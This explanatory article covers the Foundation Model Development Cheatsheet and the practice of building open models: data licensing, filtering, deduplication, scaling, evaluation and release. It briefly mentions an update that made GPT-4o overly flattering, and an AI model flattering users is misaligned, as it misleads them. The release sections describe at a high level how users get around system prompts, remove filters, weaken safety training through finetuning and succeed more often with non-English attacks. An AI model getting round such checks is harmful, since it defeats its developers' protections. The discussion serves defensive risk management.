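# The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet: a guide to building and releasing open AI models responsibly

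## What the Cheatsheet is and how it was made

The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet is a free guide for people who build AI models and release them to the public. It is available as a website, which lists more than 250 datasets, software packages, guides and standards, and as a survey paper, *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024). Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes language models, led the work with 21 co-authors. The website and the paper cover the same stages of development, from finding data to monitoring how people use the finished model, and give much the same advice on each. The paper also reviews what the available tools lack.

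### Foundation models and how developers release them

A foundation model is trained on a large and varied body of data and can then be adapted to many uses. The best known are the language models behind chatbots. Others generate images or transcribe speech.

Training comes in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous, general collection of material, much of it from the web. A text model predicts each next word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way, but it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones. That comes with finetuning, which is further training on smaller, more specific data, such as example instructions with good answers, or people's judgements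 of which of two answers is better.

Finetuning costs far less than pretraining, and Longpre and colleagues note that companies and researchers deploy finetuned models more often than raw pretrained ones. A small team therefore usually finetunes a model that someone else pretrained, and it inherits whatever the first team did well or badly.

This only works if the first team lets others have the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. A developer with the weights can run and finetune the model but cannot tell from them what data it was trained on. *The koan of an open-source LLM*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, distinguishes models with open data, training code and weights, such as OLMo and Pythia, from models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose makers published the weights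 and the code to run them. It puts closed models such as GPT-4 in a third group. On its front page, *Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, by Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, uses "open source" more narrowly than most people do, only for models whose licence meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. A model can therefore have both its weights and its data online and still not be open source.

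### The problem it was meant to solve

The guide grew out of several unusually complete model releases. In April 2023, EleutherAI published Pythia, a suite of language models that it calls the first with a reproducible and fully released technical pipeline. The LLM360 project released Amber later that year, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released OLMo in February 2024.

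OLMo is an example of what "complete" involves. According to *OLMo* (2024), the paper that came with the models, Ai2 released four variants with about 7 billion weights each and one with about 1 billion, all trained on at least 2 trillion tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads). Ai2 also released the training code, the training logs, the full training data, the code that produced that data, tools for analysing it, and hundreds of checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training. With all this, an outsider can investigate when in training a model began to show a behaviour and search the data for its source. Ai2 continued the series with OLMo 2, which its news archive lists in November 2024.

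EleutherAI argues for such releases because nobody can hold a developer accountable for design decisions it keeps private, and independent researchers can draw only weak conclusions about a model's harms without knowing those decisions.

A full release shows a newcomer how one well-equipped team built its model. It is less helpful to someone with another language, a smaller budget or a different purpose, who has to choose among hundreds of tools of uneven quality. Longpre and colleagues describe common practice in the field as often immature, and they think many outstanding resources go unused, partly because developers cannot find them and partly because they do not know what good practice is. EleutherAI argues in its announcement that the technical side of building models already gets plenty of attention, and that responsible development and release management deserve more.

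A team that has never heard of decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data, may publish scores that partly measure memorization. A team that filters web text with a crude rule may unknowingly remove a whole community's writing. Longpre and colleagues mention both problems. Their diagnosis of neglect rests on their judgement as experienced practitioners, not on a survey of which tools developers knew about. It is therefore unclear how much of the trouble comes from ignorance and how much from lack of time or incentive. The distinction matters because a list of links can only help with ignorance.

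### Who made it, and when

The authors date their selection of common benchmarks to December 2023 and the Cheatsheet as a whole to March 2024. But the paper cites a few works from May 2024, including one by Biderman and colleagues on reproducible evaluation, so March is best taken as the date of the tool collection. The website's launch date is less certain. EleutherAI's announcement refers to OLMo as already released, so the announcement dates from February 2024 at the earliest.

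Longpre and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 24 June 2024. They revised it two days later, again on 3 September, and for the last time on 17 February 2025. In 2024 they also published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed online journal. Peer review of such a survey checks its reasoning and coverage but doesn't guarantee the quality of the 250 pieces of software it lists.

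The website credits developers from twelve institutions, including Ai2, EleutherAI, Google, MIT, Princeton and Stanford, as well as Hugging Face, which runs the most popular public library of models and datasets, and Masakhane, a research community for African languages. Many contributors first proposed tools and papers. Smaller groups then each took charge of one section, according to their expertise. For instance, Peter Henderson, Sayash Kapoor and Sasha Luccioni handled the section on estimating environmental impact. Nay San led the work on speech across the sections and Gabriel Ilharco led the work on vision, as Ai2's *Contributors* page also records.

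The groups varied considerably in size. Seven people curated the sources of pretraining data, while Kevin Klyman alone handled usage monitoring and Hailey Schoelkopf alone handled educational resources and the efficient use of computing power. Others advised across sections and may also have reviewed this work, but some parts of the guide still rest on one specialist's view of a field. The credits are slightly inconsistent. According to a note on the paper's first page, every author co-led a section or a modality (a type of data, such as speech), but the detailed list names Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and Victor Sanh only as advisers. Justin Riddiough, who worked on the website with Longpre and Luca Soldaini, is not among the 23 authors.

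The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, paid for part of the work of the three EleutherAI authors, Biderman, Schoelkopf and Aviya Skowron.

### How the authors chose the tools

The curators looked for resources that developers can apply directly, such as code repositories, datasets, interactive websites, documentation standards, and lists of known risks. They added scientific papers sparingly, choosing ones that surveyed a topic or helped with an important decision. They also included stages that many development plans leave out, such as documentation and environmental impact.

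Some stages had too many tools to include them all. Thousands of repositories exist for model training alone, so the authors needed criteria for choosing among them. They considered a tool's popularity on Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub, how helpful it seemed, the quality and completeness of its documentation, and the insight it brought to the development process. In some cases they also favoured tools that few people had heard of.

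The Cheatsheet's selection criteria favour both popular and little-known resources, but it gives no weights or thresholds for settling conflicts between the two. In the section on finetuning data, for example, Longpre and colleagues tried to include more catalogues for languages with few digital resources, which would have ranked low by downloads. That exception is sensible and suits the guide's purpose better than a ranking by popularity would. However, it also means that nobody can rerun the selection. A systematic review in medicine fixes its search terms and exclusion rules in advance so that a second team can repeat it, whereas two teams applying the Cheatsheet's criteria could produce quite different lists. Longpre and colleagues concede that the principles are "incomplete and subjective", but hold that they are rigorous enough for a useful compilation.

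Subjective criteria matter more when curators can select their own work, as several could here. Alon Albalak, Kyle Lo and Soldaini curated the section on cleaning, filtering and mixing data. It includes the Dolma toolkit, which Soldaini and Lo helped write, and Online Data Mixing, a research project of Albalak's. Biderman, Schoelkopf, Ilharco and San curated the software for pretraining. The website's page for that category, Ai2's *10 Pretraining Repositories for Foundation Model Training*, lists GPT-NeoX, an EleutherAI library that Biderman co-wrote. The paper also recommends OpenCLIP, whose first author is Ilharco. Ai2's *6 Educational Resources for Foundation Model Training* lists a training "cookbook" from EleutherAI, whose three authors include Schoelkopf, the only curator of that category.

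The selection criteria contain no rule about curators citing their own work. The Cheatsheet does list the curators of each section, so a reader can check the overlap in a few minutes, and it openly describes itself as a guide "*by* foundation model developers *for* foundation model developers". Self-citation would have been hard to avoid. By early 2024 few groups had trained large models in the open, and those that had often wrote their own software for it. A rule against self-citation would have excluded GPT-NeoX, which developers had used to train models on very large clusters of processors, as well as the people best placed to know where such software breaks.

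The curators also listed alternatives to their own work. GPT-NeoX appears beside Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Hugging Face's Nanotron, and the advice on removing duplicate data names Dolma along with a Google library and one from Hugging Face. Online Data Mixing had few competitors, since the Cheatsheet describes automated tools for that task as very limited. The selection process is more likely to have hurt projects from outside this circle, which had no one among the curators to propose them. The curators also didn't test the tools against each other. A place in the Cheatsheet is therefore decent evidence that a tool worked for competent people in early 2024, but poor evidence that it was better than something missing from the list.

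### Scope

The Cheatsheet covers text, vision and speech. A team that models proteins or robot movements will find general advice in it but few tools. Ai2's *Foundation Model Resources* page names newer developers as the main audience, and the paper is meant for university researchers, start-ups and research labs, whether they pretrain a model from scratch or only finetune one. The paper recommends that large organisations with many users, such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, hold themselves to stricter standards than the Cheatsheet's, fitted to their own products.

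The guide also covers only models, not the applications built on them. A medical assistant built on a foundation model raises questions that hardly arise for a writing aid, and Longpre and colleagues do not expect general tools to answer them. They call the collection a starting point and tell developers to study the intended use themselves. They also leave readers to check that each tool is secure and still works.

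The Cheatsheet deliberately includes some conflicting advice so that developers know where the community is divided. For example, it points to standard open-source licences and also to responsible AI licences, which let people use a model but forbid listed uses. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does not allow such restrictions, so a developer cannot follow both pieces of advice for the same model. The notes beside the entries give some help with the choice.

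## Preparing the data and training the model

A small team might want to build an open model with 1 billion parameters (weights) for its own language, which has little text online. Following the Cheatsheet, the team would start with the data, because mistakes there are expensive to fix after training.

Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) are a real counterpart to this invented team. For *From Zero to Hero*, they built an open corpus and model for Armenian and published counts for nearly every step, so their work is a good check on the guide's advice.

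### Finding text the team may use

For less common languages, the Cheatsheet points to multilingual web collections such as CulturaX, which covers 167 languages, and to language communities' own catalogues, such as Masakhane's for African languages. It also advises developers to read samples of the data before committing to it, and lists search tools such as WIMBD, which finds and counts phrases in large corpora.

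Reading samples matters most for small languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 snapshots of the web into 1,868 collections, one for each language and script pair. In 70% of these, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Training on such a collection would expose a model to very little everyday writing.

A local archive may be more useful than another web crawl. Arakelyan and colleagues built ArmWeb, a corpus of 4.37 million documents, from a 15-year database of Armenian news. In their tests, models trained on ArmWeb were about 10% better at predicting unseen news than models trained on web crawls, but worse on web and encyclopedia text. Models trained on both ArmWeb and the web corpus CulturaX did best on average.

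The team also has to find out which data it is allowed to use. Longpre and colleagues write in the Cheatsheet that 65% of dataset licences on Hugging Face were missing or wrong. The figure comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit Longpre co-wrote with Mahari, Chen and colleagues. The peer-reviewed version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

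The auditors examined 1,858 finetuning datasets from 44 popular collections. For each dataset, an annotator looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than the accompanying code, then assigned the dataset to one of four classes: commercial use allowed, non-commercial use only, academic use only, or no licence found. Hugging Face's label matched the annotator's class for 655 datasets, or 35%.

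Most of the other 65% were omissions. The auditors' table shows 894 datasets (48%) for which Hugging Face listed no licence although the annotators found one, and 309 (17%) with a label of the wrong class. The worst error for a start-up, a label that allows commercial use where the creators forbade it, affected 122 datasets (about 7%). Even this number depends on the auditors' disputed decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The auditors chose popular finetuning datasets, so the percentages may not hold for pretraining corpora. They also may not hold for Hugging Face today. Checking a licence takes little effort, and the team should either read it in the original repository or paper or look the dataset up in the auditors' Data Provenance Explorer.

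### Openly licensed and translated text

Openly licensed text was scarce when the Cheatsheet came out. The Cheatsheet's example of such text, the Open License Corpus, holds 0.85 terabytes. Two collections described in 2025 are almost nine times that size.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gathered about 2 trillion tokens of government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, web text and facts from Wikidata. More than half are in the public domain. The collection covers many languages but unevenly, with 46.5 billion tokens of Spanish, 4.4 billion of Estonian and just under 1 billion of Irish. Much of the public-domain material is at least 80 years old, so Langlais and colleagues had to correct scanning errors and filter out language that readers would now find offensive.

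*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Longpre, Biderman and three other Cheatsheet authors worked on it. The text is mainly in English, so the invented team could use it only for the English part of its mixture.

Kandpal and colleagues also doubt some of Common Corpus's licences. They worry about "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. They therefore excluded the paper catalogue OpenAlex and the transcript collection YouTube Commons from their own dataset, but Common Corpus contains material from both. Langlais and colleagues record a source and licence for the vast majority of documents in Common Corpus, so a cautious team can exclude that material.

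Developers can now train a decent model on openly licensed data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens, and it beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It was weaker on tests of common sense, perhaps because hobby sites and personal blogs are rare in its training data, the Common Pile. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 times as many tokens, did better on most tests.

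Machine translation is another way to get more text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) contains about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from the same 155 million English documents. That is far more than most of these languages have online, but the subjects and opinions are those of English-language websites. The corpus's licence covers only the database, not the rights in the underlying text.

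### Filtering and removing duplicates

The team first filters by language, which is harder for a small language than the tools' accuracy scores suggest. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages in the team's language and 1 million in a larger, closely related one. A classifier that mislabels just 1% of the larger language adds 10,000 wrong pages. Even if it finds all 1,000 right ones, 91% of the collection is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report real cases with contamination above 90%. They listed words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere, then discarded most documents that had none of them.

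They also set the classifier's confidence threshold separately for each language. The best threshold was above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili. Applying the Arabic threshold to Swahili would throw away a lot of good text.

Quality filters have the same problem. A rule about average word length that suits English doesn't work for Chinese, whose words have fewer characters, or German, whose words have more. Penedo and colleagues adjusted such rules using statistics from each language's own text, such as its Wikipedia. The resulting data produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages they tested. This largely addresses the Cheatsheet's complaint that data tools are built for English, though 14 languages are a small sample of the 1,868 collections. In some languages, a dataset tuned to that language alone still did better. Longpre and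 colleagues' advice to involve native speakers throughout still holds.

A clean source may need little filtering. Arakelyan and colleagues dropped documents shorter than 100 characters and tidied the spacing. They didn't use a quality classifier because such filters are designed to remove web clutter, which their database didn't have, and can discard good text.

The next step is to remove duplicates, which waste computing power and make a model more likely to memorize passages. The Armenian team found 380,359 exact copies among 5.8 million documents, then another 921,487 near copies, since newspapers often reprint each other's stories.

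MinHash is the usual method for finding near copies. It splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses them into 112 numbers. The chance that two documents agree on any one number equals the proportion of their combined sequences that they share. MinHash puts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and flags two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group match. If the shared proportion is *s*, the chance of a flag is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% for documents that share half their sequences and 92% for those that share four-fifths. Arakelyan and colleagues present these settings as tuned to news, but Penedo and colleagues used the same ones for every language, so they are a reasonable place to start.

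The Cheatsheet advises developers to consider whether duplicates might help, and there is now evidence that some do. Penedo and colleagues noticed that their quality filters rejected an unusually large share of pages that appeared only once or had very many copies. Pages with a moderate number of copies tended to be better. They kept one copy of each page, recorded how many copies there had been, and repeated the promising pages up to ten times in training. Models trained this way generally performed better.

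### Keeping test questions out

Even a partial leak of test questions into the training data can change a model's ranking. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions leaked, and the model answers all of them correctly. If it gets half of the remaining 900 right, it scores 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, though it would score only 50% on new questions. It would rank above a model that scored 54% without having trained on any of the test questions.

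To prevent this, the team searches its training data for long word sequences that also occur in the tests. The Cheatsheet lists code for this from BigCode, an open project on code models, and notes that exact-match deduplication tools such as Dolma's also work. Arakelyan and colleagues removed every document that shared a 13-word sequence with any of ten Armenian test sets, a total of 147,101 documents (3.3%).

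They then searched the Armenian parts of three public collections and found overlaps in 7.9% of documents in CulturaX, 10.9% in HPLT and 17.4% in FineWeb2. These are percentages of training documents, not leaked questions, so they can't be used directly in the sum above. Most of the overlap was with test sets that measure how well a model predicts ordinary text from Wikipedia or FineWeb2 itself. For multiple-choice tests written by people, the rate was at most 0.06%. But in three of those tests, only 20% to 53% of the questions were long enough for a 13-word search to find, so the low rate is weak evidence that their questions didn't leak into the training data.

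A team that uses translated data has to search for test questions both before and after translation. The source can contain test questions in English, and once these are translated, a search for the English wording will miss them.

### Choosing the mixture

The team must now decide how often to train the model on each kind of text. Developers commonly give extra weight to edited text such as books and Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues instead trained a small model on each large source and used the results to set the weights by judgement. They found that an automatic method, MixMin, did no better.

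Longpre and colleagues had argued that developers should define data quality for a particular purpose, because well-written text can still be wrong for the task. Arakelyan and colleagues' work is a good example. They continued pretraining Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-E4B on professionally written Armenian news. The model became more fluent but lost up to 21.2 percentage points on a reading-comprehension test. A lower learning rate recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Adding mathematics and science problems translated from English more than made up the rest, and the final model averaged 2.2 points above the original. The translated problems were only 6% of its training mixture, alongside 69% news, 20% English web text and 5% code.

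Text in another language doesn't always help. When the Armenian team replaced part of the news with Russian, small models trained from scratch got steadily worse at Armenian as the Russian share rose. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 38 languages help or hinder each other, so a team working in one of them can check the results before paying for its own tests.

### Documentation and removal requests

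Longpre and colleagues want teams to start documenting their data while they are still collecting it, when they can easily record where each file came from and what each filter removed. In 2024, they complained that most dataset descriptions were short, inconsistent and impossible to reproduce a dataset from.

One response is Croissant-RAI, a format introduced in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024). Earlier templates used free text, which software cannot easily search or compare. Croissant-RAI has fixed fields that search engines can index, covering details such as how people collected and labelled the data, what personal information it contains, and its known limits. But the format can't ensure that the entries are true, and the licence audit shows how often people get even a single field wrong.

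The team should also remove personal information before release and test the tool it uses. Langlais and colleagues used Presidio, a free Microsoft program, and found that its standard settings caught phone numbers in only 55% to 60% of the texts that had them. Adding their own search patterns raised the rate to 85%.

Some people will still ask the team to remove their text. The Cheatsheet suggests providing a contact address, a way for people to check whether a dataset includes their work, and, if possible, an automatic removal process like BigCode's. Deleting a document from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the team needs to decide in advance what it will do about the model. Langlais and colleagues recount that the developer of GEITje, a Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about the Dutch corpus it was trained on.

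### Training

The team's biggest decision is whether to train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one. Arakelyan and colleagues released an adapted Gemma, and trained small models from scratch mainly to compare datasets. Adapting is usually better for a team with little text, because the existing model already has general knowledge from other languages. But the result is less open, because the team can document only the data it added.

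A team that does train from scratch should use existing software, because pretraining spreads the work over many processors and a bug can make the model worse without producing an error message. Several tools the Cheatsheet recommends were still in use well after 2024. Penedo and colleagues trained their test models with Nanotron, and Arakelyan and colleagues used Megatron. Both groups identified languages with GlotLID, and Kandpal and colleagues cleaned the Common Pile with the Dolma toolkit.

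Scaling laws help with the choice of size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a larger model will perform. Arakelyan and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and arrived at:

error = 490,000 × N^(−0.795) + 0.439

Here N is the number of parameters, and the error measures how badly the model predicts unseen Armenian text. The last term estimates the error that would remain no matter how large the model grew. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the formula gave an error of 0.4675, and the measured error was 0.4697. The formula also implies that doubling the team's model from 1 to 2 billion parameters would reduce the error by only 3%. Doubling the model would take four times the computation, because the formula assumes that the amount of training text grows with the model.

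That assumption follows a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. For the invented team, this means 20 billion tokens, which it may not have. ArmWeb has 1.15 billion tokens, so the team would have to repeat it about 17 times. Repetition helps up to a point. In the Armenian tests, a 410-million-parameter model's error fell from 0.649 after one pass to 0.559 after four and 0.526 after eight, but those tests did not include 17 passes.

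The token count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Gemma's tokenizer splits the average Armenian word into 4.15 tokens, while one that Arakelyan and colleagues built for Armenian splits it into 1.48. ArmWeb is therefore 3.3 billion tokens long with Gemma's tokenizer and 1.15 billion with the Armenian one. The finished model also takes less compute to run with the Armenian tokenizer, because it needs about a third as many steps to write a word.

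The Cheatsheet warns that the 20-token rule leaves out the cost of running the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. Once users have put 60 billion tokens through the team's model, running it will have taken as much computation as training it. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money by training a smaller model for longer. Recent developers have trained small models for much longer than the rule recommends. Qwen 3 0.6B, for example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which Langlais and colleagues put at 3,000 times the recommended amount.

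Longpre and colleagues also complained that research on scaling laws concentrated on text and was hard for newcomers to apply. *ATLAS*, which Longpre led, extends this research to more than 400 training languages through 774 experiments. This helps address the neglect of languages other than English, but images, speech and video need separate work.

### Energy and carbon

The Cheatsheet asks developers to report energy use and carbon emissions separately. The team's own training run shows why:

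- **Computation:** 6 × 1 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.
- **Time:** at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic speed for one modern data-centre GPU, about 83 hours.
- **Energy:** at 0.7 kilowatts, plus 20% for cooling and other overhead, about 70 kilowatt-hours.
- **Carbon:** 28 kg of CO2 on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, or 3.5 kg on one that emits 0.05 kg.

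The two runs are identical except for their power supply, so the second is no more efficient, even though it emits one-eighth as much carbon. Energy use is therefore a better measure of the team's engineering than carbon emissions, which better measure its effect on the climate.

The formula is rough but usable. Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on what works out to about 5 trillion tokens. The formula predicts 25,000 GPU-hours for that run, and they report 23,040. For their 350-million-parameter model, it predicts about 1,500 hours, but training took 2,944, so a team should leave a wide margin in its budget.

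The final run is also only part of the total. Arakelyan and colleagues compared eight data mixtures using 410-million-parameter models. By the same formula, those comparisons would have taken three-quarters as much computation as the invented team's whole run, which is why Longpre and colleagues want developers to count experiments too. They list tools such as CodeCarbon that estimate a run's footprint, but warn that the simpler tools are less accurate and that Nvidia had not disclosed the emissions from making its GPUs.

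They proposed a label like Energy Star, the efficiency mark on household appliances, so that ordinary users could compare AI services. The label would have to rate energy per task, because if it rated carbon emissions, a wasteful model could earn a good mark just by running in a country with clean electricity.

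## Evaluating and releasing the model

The hypothetical team now has a 1-billion-parameter model, finetuned to summarize news and answer questions in its language. The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet advises developers to test a model for its intended uses, then for likely failures and misuses. For this team, that could mean asking native speakers to check summaries against the original articles, counting how often the model invents facts about local politicians, and testing how readily it writes fake news.

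The team will find few ready-made safety tests. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on a model's safety training work much better in languages other than English, so an English test is a poor substitute.

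### Why scores on the same test differ

The team will also want to compare its model with others, but it shouldn't just copy their published scores. Longpre and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an investigation into why LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Staff ran the same questions through three scoring programs:

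| Scoring program | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Evaluation Harness, from EleutherAI (early 2023) | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The original code checked which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM made the model write a letter, and counted any other word as wrong. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly. LLaMA was well ahead in two of the programs and 4 points behind in the third. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code.

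Prompt format alone can change a model's score. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google advertised a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate prompting method, but compared it with a GPT-4 score from a plain prompt. With the plain prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Mai and Liang reran 25 models with standard prompts, and their scores differed from the developers' by up to 5 points. All but one of the open-weight models scored within 2 points of the developers' figures.

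Decoding settings determine how the software picks each word from the model's predictions. One of them, temperature, controls how often it picks a less likely word. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that different programs for running the same science test, GPQA-Diamond, use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one recent model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that range is about 12 answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

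The choice of metric also affects how large an improvement appears. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If the metric is the share of correct steps, the model scores 80%. If all five must be right, it scores 0.8⁵, or 33%. Raising the model's accuracy to 90% per step would add 10 points to the first score and 26 to the second.

Human reviewers may recognize which model wrote an answer, lack the expertise to judge it, or prefer longer answers regardless of quality.

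Longpre and colleagues ask developers to publish test scripts that others can run, with the exact prompts and settings. If a rival hasn't published its script, the team should rerun the test in a public codebase. The Evaluation Harness is still a good choice. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 of *lm-evaluation-harness* in May 2026, which fixed an error that had corrupted GPQA answers containing brackets, so the team should record which version it used.

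A published script also helps users check companies that host the model. Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected the scores of open models more than anything else, because some hosts returned errors or cut answers short.

### Testing whole systems and real use

Longpre and colleagues want developers to evaluate whole systems because people rarely use a bare model. A chatbot also has hidden instructions, filters and an interface, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous. The risk also depends on the user's situation. A bank employee and a fraudster might both ask for a polite email about a locked account, and evaluators who look only at the model's answer can't tell the two uses apart.

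The team can test its own demonstration website this way, but not the products that others will build with its weights. It should test both the website and the bare model and report the results separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a ranking of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their makers' services, but runs open-weight models without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to compare what a determined person could get from each model, but it is less useful for judging a well-run service built on an open-weight model.

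Longpre and colleagues also want tests drawn from real use. They suggest collecting real conversations, asking experts to write tasks from their own work, and watching people use the system. Each method has limits. For example, WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share, may reflect only the kind of people who volunteer. But watching users can reveal mistakes that no benchmark would. When researchers studied how Aboriginal Australians used an information-retrieval app, they found that the evaluation was based on false assumptions about the app's users.

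Third, they ask for harm categories based on observation. Researchers often build lists of harms by grouping existing benchmarks, which can leave them studying only the harms they already have tests for. Instead, testers could try to make the model fail in any way they like, then sort the failures into categories. They might discover a problem that no English list contains, such as a local slur.

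### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks are still worth running because the team can repeat them after every change to the model, whereas a user study may take weeks. They also allow comparisons between developers, provided everyone runs the same ones. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models to make the results comparable. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* argues that leaderboards of fixed tests can also help people find new models.

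These tests could become cheaper still. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough when each was chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Running all eight benchmarks therefore gives much less than eight times the information of running one.

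The Cheatsheet mentions a standard safety benchmark that MLCommons, a non-profit AI consortium, was planning. That benchmark now exists as AILuminate. It has more than 24,000 prompts per language, in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. It grades each system against a reference system. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a system that does so for 1% to 3% is graded "Good".

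MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models were benchmarked. But the safety test covers only English, French and Chinese, and it uses single questions rather than conversations. The hypothetical team can use the test's hazard categories but will have to write its own prompts.

### Protections that users can remove

Longpre and colleagues describe three kinds of protection, "roughly ordered by effectiveness" from weakest to strongest. The first is a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It requires no training, but users can often get around it. The second is alignment training, which uses judgements from people or another model to teach the model preferred behaviour. Later finetuning can weaken it, even when the new data is harmless. The third is guardrails, filters outside the model that check requests and answers.

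This order makes sense for a service that the developer runs, but it doesn't work for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can disable external filters. Against a malicious user with the weights, a guardrail may be the weakest of the three protections, since alignment training is at least part of the model. Longpre and three other Cheatsheet authors worked on this later paper, which corrects the guide's advice.

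Developers also can't recall an open-weight model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The team should still release a filter with its model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers something to build on. A newspaper that uses the model has good reason to keep the filter on.

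A filter that the team can download is safer to rely on than one that depends on another company's service. The Cheatsheet lists Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is. The service will close on 31 December 2026 and offer no direct help with moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who used it to measure toxicity will then be unable to rerun their tests. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for building measurement tools. The Cheatsheet also lists Llama Guard, an open-weight filter from Meta, which the team could keep running even if Meta stopped supporting it.

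### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

For open-weight models, removing dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it, may be more effective. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including Cheatsheet co-lead Biderman, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

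The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. The strictest version removed all of them. Another version used a small classifier late in training to keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The filtered models did worse on questions about the targeted subject and no worse on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining. But O'Brien and colleagues used harmless stand-in questions to measure knowledge and did not test the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

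Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole field of science, but does little about simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish, partly because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

Some evidence also comes from real use. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of the image model Stable Diffusion and links the removal of sexual images from the training data to less use of the model for sexual content, though the generations may have differed in other ways too. It also reports that a model from Alibaba became popular for sexual content even though the company had filtered its data.

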